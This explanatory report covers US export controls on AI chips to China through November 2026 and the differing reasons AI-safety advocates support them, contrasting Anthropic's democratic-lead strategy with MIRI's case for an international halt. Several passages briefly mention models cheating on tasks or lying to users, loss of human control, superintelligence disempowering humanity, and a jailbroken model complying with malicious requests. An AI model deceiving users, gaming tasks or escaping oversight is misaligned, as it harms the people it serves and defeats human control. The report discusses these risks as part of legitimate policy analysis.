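# Why AI safety advocates support AI chip export controls for different reasons

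## What the chip controls restrict and who supports them

The United States restricts sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China through export controls, rules that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad or that forbid the sale. The Commerce Department imposed the first broad controls on AI chips, and on the equipment for making them, in October 2022. It has revised them several times since, most recently in November 2026. Its stated purpose is national security.

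Some of the firmest supporters also back the controls because they think AI systems could soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because their developers fail to control them. They agree that China should not be free to buy the best chips, but disagree about what the restriction is for. Some want democracies to reach powerful AI first. Others want an international limit or halt on AI development, enforced through control of chips. Some people with the same fears doubt the policy altogether, because it may make an agreement with China harder to reach.

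### Why chips

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The arithmetic is simple, but a single chip would need centuries to do enough of it to train a leading model, so companies divide the work among tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips of the same kind. People in the field call this processing power compute. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, spoke of data centres that might one day hold millions of these chips.

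Governments can control chips more easily than the other inputs to AI. Research ideas spread through papers and the people who know them, and a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks. But anyone who wants to use a hundred thousand chips needs a willing seller, a building to house them and a power supply.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most AI developers use and relies on TSMC to manufacture them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. Each of these three stages of the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few firms that they, or the governments over them, can cut others off. The US also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on its technology, under what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule. *A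 Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, describes US allies Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants who still push back on parts of the policy.

How long this hold will last is uncertain. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy (2024) judged the American lead in compute stable for now because Chinese factories were making too few advanced chips even for China's own needs. He also said this situation depended on current conditions, and he expected it to end eventually.

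### How a licence requirement works

A company that wants to ship AI servers to a customer in Shanghai first checks whether the Commerce Control List covers the chips inside them. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000.

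The company then checks the destination, the customer and the customer's owners. A Chinese firm cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery elsewhere, because the requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any other country. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) traces this rule to November 2023 and reports that the Commerce Department confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026.

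If a chip sale needs a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency inside the Commerce Department. Under a review policy called "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its merits. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

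The Entity List is a separate instrument that names particular companies. Sellers need a licence to supply those companies with goods that would not otherwise require one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the list and consults the Treasury where appropriate (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*). Commerce leads the committee.

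### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military applications, according to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules also had a broader aim. At a public briefing six days later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS tied them to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

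The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links but nearly the same processing power. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* lists the other changes: BIS imposed licence requirements for 43 countries to stop firms from routing chips to China through third parties, controlled more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 13 names to the Entity List. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

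By then the US government had also abandoned a much broader policy, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration announced this worldwide licensing system in January 2025, in its last days in office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps on computing power. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time.

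Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, so nobody enforced it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The older controls on China stayed in force.

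On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. The legal change followed in January 2026 and shows how much a review policy matters. China did not come off any list. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP, with a limit on memory speed as well, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter certified several things:

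- American customers would wait no longer for their own orders, and factories would not divert capacity from them.
- Shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory would test the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer would screen its customers, including those who used the chips over the internet.

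Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, remained under a presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the sales of weaker chips in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

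All of these rules applied to the movement of chips. A Chinese company could still rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, which is known as remote access. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Southeast Asian data centres have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since 2022. Singh cites a projection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Smuggling is different because the chips themselves enter China without a licence. The company at the centre of the 2026 dispute rents computing power and is also accused of smuggling chips.

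That company is Megaspeed International, of Singapore. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that it sells Chinese firms computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of the chips. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a chronology of the case in a joint statement, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. Investigators opened a case in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported chips to China illicitly.

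The cabinet was divided over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Curi and Caputo, relying on unnamed sources, wrote that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025. By their account, he held back because he feared escalating the trade war with China. The same sources described a meeting in the White House Situation Room in early November 2026 at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why the company was still not listed. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place.

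Bessent made the complaint on television on 13 November, which is better evidence of the split. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months all favoured listing Megaspeed, and that the decision lay with Commerce, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

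BIS released a new rule on 16 November, just as Trump set off for China to meet President Xi Jinping, and it took effect on 19 November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It is odd for an agency to volunteer this about its own regulation, and it suggests that Commerce had lost the argument.

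The most novel part of the rule covers data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the full output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. The seller must obtain records of how the data centre screens its customers, so it cannot avoid the rule by not asking, and a refusal to supply the records counts against the sale. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the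 rule if their use changes. Operators who were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing power used only to recommend products or content to consumers is exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Firms headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their transactions monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. According to the same article, BIS maintains in the rule's preamble that its older regulations already required a licence where a Chinese firm was the indirect purchaser of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing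 power. BIS advises companies that read those regulations differently to report their own violations. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, objected that BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to the listing, and that Megaspeed could therefore still buy foreign-made chips. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), which reports his criticism, says this applies only to chips that no other American rule covers. National Law Review reports that BIS kept a worldwide rule for advanced chips made abroad, so the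 gap may be narrower than he suggested.

The table sets out where the main kinds of sale stood at the start of December 2026.

| Sale | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to a buyer in China | Case by case, if the exporter provides the certifications |
| More powerful AI chips to a buyer in China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country | Presumption of denial |
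| Advanced AI chips to the five higher-risk countries | Case by case; no licence for US-headquartered firms that report monthly |
| Advanced AI chips for a data centre that provides over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Case by case |
| Any goods under US export rules to Megaspeed and the six other listed firms | Presumption of denial |

Three of the six rows let officials decide the outcome, so the force of the November rule depends on how BIS uses that discretion. Congress has taken an interest in this. Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’* reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sought a hearing on chip smuggling for 2 December. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* relays a CBS News report that Lutnick had agreed to testify before a Senate committee on 10 December.

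### Who supports the controls

Most of the officials and legislators involved were concerned with Chinese military power, espionage, trade and the enforcement of existing law, not AI catastrophe. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by a supporter who works on the controls, divides the policy's backers into researchers concerned only with safety, China hawks and protectionists. The hawks see China as an adversary or an abusive state, and would want to deny it a militarily useful technology even if AI posed no special danger. The protectionists want to guard American business interests. The author describes being somewhere in the middle, worried about both human extinction and mass surveillance. Many people whom such a scheme would place in one group probably have mixed concerns too.

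People concerned about AI risk are a minority in this coalition, but they may have had an outsized role in developing the idea behind it. The Cairo Review essay traces the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint to researchers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. By its account, these researchers first wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, and their focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022 as the idea reached Washington officials who were already thinking about chokepoints. This is a critic's account and may overstate how much a small community influenced a policy that hawks had their own reasons to want, but it helps explain why people with such different aims came to support the same rules.

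This report focuses on two groups within that minority, both concerned about AI risk. *Lead advocates* support the controls mainly to keep democracies ahead of China. The best known is Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. *Halt advocates* want an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, takes this position. Halt advocates see the controls as a first step, since a government that wants to stop dangerous training runs has to know where the chips are and be able to withhold them.

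All of these people can be classified using the three strategies for American AI exports that Winter-Levy distinguished in his paper. *Control* means keeping the most advanced technology within a small circle of allies. *Diffusion* means selling it widely, so that the world comes to depend on American products before Chinese ones are ready. *Leverage* means trading access for concessions. Winter-Levy was writing in December 2024, largely about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He called his categories crude, and they fit a dispute over China only loosely.

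Winter-Levy's "control" strategy includes both the safety advocates who want to preserve a lead in AI and the hawks, who he thought saw preserving lead time as enough to justify export controls. His clearest example of the strategy was a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to transform the balance of power within years and wanted its infrastructure kept out of unreliable hands.

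The arguments for controls fit halt advocates less neatly, though one that Winter-Levy listed suits them well: every additional country with large clusters of chips joins the race and leaves the others less room for caution. Their hopes for an agreement seem closer to the idea of using access to chips as leverage. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that countries wanting American chips be required to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft and keep registries of where their chips are. But such conditions make continued development safer, while halt advocates want development to stop.

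Diffusion is mostly the view of opponents of the controls, including chipmakers, venture capitalists and advocates of open-source software. The administration partly shares it, since Kessler's defence of the H200 sales is a diffusion argument. Protectionists partly agree with both sides. They would welcome the January 2026 conditions that put American customers first, but might not welcome a ban that cost Nvidia its Chinese revenue. Winter-Levy found that a disagreement about speed underlies the dispute between control and diffusion. Those who expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years value even a short delay for a rival, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, see little point in one. Lead advocates and halt advocates generally agree on that question.

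Advocates tend to divide by how hard they think alignment is. Those who expect careful developers to solve it tend to worry most about who controls the resulting systems, so they want democracies to build them first. Those who think nobody is close to solving it tend to expect superintelligence to be as deadly from an American laboratory as from a Chinese one, so they want a stop that binds both countries. This division has exceptions. A person can think alignment is very hard and still favour an American lead, hoping the leader will use it for safety research. A person can also think alignment is fairly easy and still want a halt, because they believe no government should hold that much power.

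## The case for preserving a democratic lead

The best-known argument for preserving a democratic lead comes from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay is mostly about how AI could improve health and reduce poverty, but Amodei also warned that AI would not automatically favour democracy, because it is likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats already rely on. He therefore wanted democracies to have the advantage when "powerful AI" arrives. By this he meant a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once.

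Amodei proposed an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, building larger systems quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would combine the pressure of military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same terms. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no rival left.

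The only purpose of export controls in this plan is to slow the coalition's rivals. The coalition must also move fast itself, which is in tension with wanting to be careful.

### Why cheaper training did not weaken the case

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. If good AI needed so few chips, the case for controls looked weaker. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls now mattered more.

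Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers use more computation to train them. He illustrated this with made-up figures. If a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less, and a discovery that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. He guessed that such discoveries were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year.

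DeepSeek's result was unremarkable on that trend. Amodei estimated that V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, at about the expected cost. The difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. The $6 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and Amodei estimated that they cost about $1 billion.

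The argument depends mostly on what companies do with the savings from cheaper training. Amodei expected them to spend as much as before or more, and to train smarter models with the money, because each gain in intelligence is worth so much. Suppose two developers, one with 50,000 chips and the other with a million, learn the same trick for making training four times cheaper. Both get further than they would have, but the second can still do twenty times as much training as the first. Amodei concluded that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

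He was sure that several American companies would have the chips, and he called export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting them too. Smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips through, but he thought it far harder to hide $10 billion of trade than $1 billion. He did not expect China's own chips to compete with American ones any time soon.

If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI. Amodei doubted that the two would stay balanced, because China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base to support them. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage".

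This is a good answer to the claim that efficiency makes controls pointless, but it only addresses countries' relative positions. Some dangers depend on a model's absolute ability, such as whether it can help design a biological weapon. If the compute needed to train a given model falls fourfold a year, one that takes a million chips today would take about 60,000 in two years, and a country under export controls might well have that many. The controls would delay dangers of this kind by a few years at most.

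In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he called that timescale almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still thought powerful AI likely if progress continued for another year or two. If powerful AI keeps taking longer than he expects, the controls will help less than he hoped. He would still keep them because, as he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry regardless of what the US sells it, so American chips would only help China in the meantime.

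### Fear of authoritarian power, and time for safety

Amodei wants China to stay behind in AI because he fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, and because he thinks a lead would let democracies build it more carefully. He often gives both reasons together, but they rest on different premises.

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains Dario Amodei's fullest account of how AI could strengthen authoritarian governments. A dictator today needs people to carry out his orders, and many of them will only go so far in treating others inhumanely. AI could replace them. Amodei describes drones that follow every citizen, and systems that read a whole country's messages and detect disloyalty before anyone can organise. A government with such AI could also overpower countries without it. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, since AI might locate the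 submarines that carry them. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where retaliation made sense. Even a balance of power would leave each bloc free to repress its own people. China worries him most because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.

The safety reason is less obvious, because people in AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years against racing. When Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked how he had come to his present view, Amodei said that if the two countries were level at every stage, each would have good reason to keep advancing the technology. Anyone who proposed safety legislation in Washington would hear that China would use the delay to jump ahead, an argument he called "absolutely correct". Holding a rival back lets a country stay in front without going faster and leaving itself less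 time for care.

If the United States were two years ahead, Amodei said, it might spend six months making sure its own systems are safe and still be ahead by a year and a half. He called this his best guess at how to have both safety and a lead, but said it might prove futile. He also thought two years was about the largest lead anyone could achieve.

American companies are also racing one another, so they would have to slow down together to use a lead over China for safety. Amodei's solution is domestic law, which can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, whereas no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. Export controls can therefore give American developers time, but something else has to make them use it for safety, and whether they would is a separate empirical question.

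Theft could also erase the lead. A government that stole a finished model could soon run it, although Amodei thought building a successor would be much harder. He told Schneider that keeping the strongest models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI itself.

A margin of this size makes sense only if alignment is not too hard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says there is a real risk that AI will turn against people, but he rejects arguments from first principles that this is inevitable or even probable. Someone who expects alignment to take decades would see little use in six months, or even in the full two years. Amodei also thinks stopping is impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce a promise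 from them. He thinks international politics will allow at most a slight slowdown, which would use up some of the lead.

The two reasons also conflict, because every month that a democracy spends on caution shortens the lead that protects it from China. Amodei admits a "genuine tension" between them. He told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path. This suggests that fear of authoritarian power matters more to him than the need for caution, since two democracies racing each other would still be tempted to cut corners, even if they found a treaty easier to reach.

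### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned this argument into a policy paper, *2028*, in May 2026. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, the US government has tightened the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. When an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to write the rules for AI, and Washington has more leverage to draw Beijing into cooperating on AI governance. In the other scenario, the government has left loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China uses them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries,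 because Chinese firms can use American chips at home and export their own.

Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would be a large change. It blamed the narrow gap on smuggling, on chips rented in other countries, and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accused Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. It also cited estimates that China's shortage of compute was growing, and doubted that better engineering would make up for it, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. This goes beyond the January 2025 argument, in which both sides shared the gains in efficiency, by claiming that the side with more chips also finds more of those gains.

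The paper repeats the safety reason more cautiously. Anthropic says a neck-and-neck race would probably press companies to release models without prudent testing, and could make governments reluctant to regulate. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

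These figures are a reason to care which country leads, but they do not show that a closer race makes developers less careful. By Anthropic's own account, American models refused most of the requests even though the Chinese labs had stayed close behind.

Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the US has a large lead in capabilities, because a lead gives the US more influence over safety practices elsewhere. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had been sceptical of talks but thought them worth trying. He stressed instead that compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might change the situation, and told safety advocates who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce that evidence. If both governments came to fear the technology itself, it is not obvious why one would need to be far ahead before they could agree.

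The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Close the gaps that let Chinese labs obtain compute through smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for example by making clear in law that it is illegal.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to rely on Chinese systems.

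Each of these measures slows China or helps American companies, and none requires anyone to use the lead for safety. They follow directly from the fear of authoritarian power, but they advance safety only if other laws make companies use the extra time for it.

Advocates of preserving a democratic lead have had mixed success. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged the government not to let China buy H200-class chips in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, which he submitted to a Senate subcommittee. Six days later President Trump announced that China could buy them. Chhabra also asked for action on remote access, which BIS has since restricted. Amodei had been less concerned about remote access in early 2025. He told ChinaTalk that a cloud company can cut off a customer instantly, while a buyer who owns the chips can keep training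 models. He still wanted large-scale renting stopped eventually.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the US government require outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. He compared this to aircraft regulation.

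In the same essay, Amodei gives the controls a more modest purpose, listing them with transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs as measures that "preserve optionality". He says safety advocates had concentrated on such measures because little else seemed politically possible, but that they are not enough. "Preserve optionality" describes chip controls well, since a government can lift a ban at any time but cannot easily recover chips already exported. The phrase also leaves open what the options are for, and a person could want them for a race, a treaty or a halt.

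In a section on geopolitics, Amodei returns to the entente strategy. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Under this strategy, members of a democratic coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The United States would tighten its controls and coordinate them with its allies, and Amodei calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also align their safety rules, help defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would join.

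### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so depriving them of chips would help it whether or not doing so made anyone safer. Its proposals on distillation and exports are even closer to its own business. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hinted at a similar suspicion about the call to build AI quickly in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 reply to the entente strategy. He noted in passing that tobacco and oil companies had also found creative arguments against regulation.

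Anthropic's defence is that it has turned business away. Chhabra told the senators that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve firms majority-owned by companies from China and other restricted regions, wherever those firms operate. He said this put national security ahead of short-term profit. Anthropic presumably lost some paying customers, but some of them might have used its models to build competing products, so the policy also protected its business.

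Amodei proposed blocking chip sales in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition front-page news. This is slight evidence that Anthropic's position was not a reaction to that competition. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had by then been tracking DeepSeek for a long time and saw it as probably the most capable developer in China.

Chipmakers that oppose the controls also have a financial interest, so motives alone cannot settle the question. Motives do affect how much to take on trust, however. Outsiders can check claims about smuggling or Chinese chip production, but not what Anthropic would do with a two-year lead. A promise of restraint from the company should therefore count for less than a law that requires it.

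Some supporters of the lead do not work for AI companies. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote an op-ed with Amodei calling for stronger controls, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. In a passage that Amodei later quoted, they argued that Huawei's chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that China seemed to be struggling to meet even its own needs. The passage is about China's capacity, not the dangers of AI, so Pottinger may be closer to the China hawks than to Amodei.

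Leopold Aschenbrenner is a clearer example of someone who holds both concerns. Tegmark names him with Amodei as an advocate of the entente strategy. According to Tegmark, both men accept that machines smarter than humans could take over, and disagree with him only in expecting humans to keep control. The case for a lead therefore does not depend on Anthropic's finances, although Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is still close to the industry.

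### Whether the aim is dominance

Some critics see the plan as a bid for American supremacy, and the phrases "durable advantage" and "eternal 1991" do make it sound like one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented the January 2025 essay as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by China. Tegmark wrote that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objected that Amodei treats China as an existential threat and never mentions the United Nations. Anthropic has sometimes used such language itself, as when Chhabra described his recommendations as ways to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI".

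Amodei wrote in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life: "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." He told ChinaTalk that a company could separate these benefits from military uses by keeping the model in its own data centres and selling access over the internet. Chinese researchers could use it to develop a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently, while the company blocked questions about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. He added that the plan was not to crush America's adversaries, which he doubted would work. He said the world would eventually need some form of international governance, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it from a position of strength.

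Anthropic has not kept to the assurance of early 2025. Chhabra testified that the company bars access to its models from China, and he asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions. He expressed regret for well-meaning Chinese users, whom he called victims of their own government's system and policies. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the ban, since a provider cannot always tell a chemist from a weapons programme, or an ordinary customer from one copying the model. The assurance was hard to reconcile with the entente strategy from the start, because the strategy uses AI's benefits as an incentive, which works only if the coalition can withhold them.

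The military half of Amodei's answer is also incomplete. He wants both to prevent China from becoming dominant and to achieve superiority over China, which are different aims. He justifies favoring democracies on the grounds that they normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party. His reason is that AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around those safeguards. The strict limits he wants on domestic surveillance and propaganda would protect the citizens of democracies but do little to reassure Beijing.

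Whether the democracies would need to come to terms with China depends on how long their lead would last. If two years is the most anyone can achieve, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, they would need to do so fairly soon, and his talk of negotiation is easy to believe. If AI that builds better AI can make a short lead permanent, they might never need to. Amodei has raised both possibilities, and a Chinese official would be prudent to plan for the second. The coalition described in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is open to new members, but China could join only by accepting standards that the democracies had already written.

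## The case for building toward international limits or a halt

Amodei's strategy depends on careful developers being able to control the AI they build. Halt advocates think no developer can do this yet. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI that if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything like their current understanding, "a loss-of-control scenario will result". If he is right, keeping democracies ahead would only affect which country loses control first.

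Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team give fuller reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a complete draft treaty. They point out that nobody can read a model's weights well enough to say why it made a choice, or adjust them to give it a chosen goal. Developers still fail at easier problems, such as stopping some models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower humanity before anyone corrected the mistake. Scher and colleagues present this as a reason to doubt that alignment will be solved in time, but don't claim to prove that it won't be.

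MIRI's staff argue for a treaty without claiming that extinction is certain, because they consider even a 10% chance of it unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. They think the danger is much greater than that, but someone who accepts Amodei's number could still want a halt if they believed governments could enforce one. Amodei believes governments cannot, so the dispute is at least as much about whether a halt is feasible as about the size of the risk.

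A halt by one country alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but no other country did, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. They want a halt that could last decades, so it has to cover every country.

Halt advocates and lead advocates both want to control chips because officials can count them, but lead advocates compare China's stock with America's. Scher and colleagues, on the halt side, care about the total number of unmonitored chips worldwide, so an unmonitored data centre in Virginia matters to them as much as one in Shanghai.

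### What the draft agreement would prohibit

The central rule sets legal limits, called training thresholds, on the computation used to train one model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on a chip.

| Computation used | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
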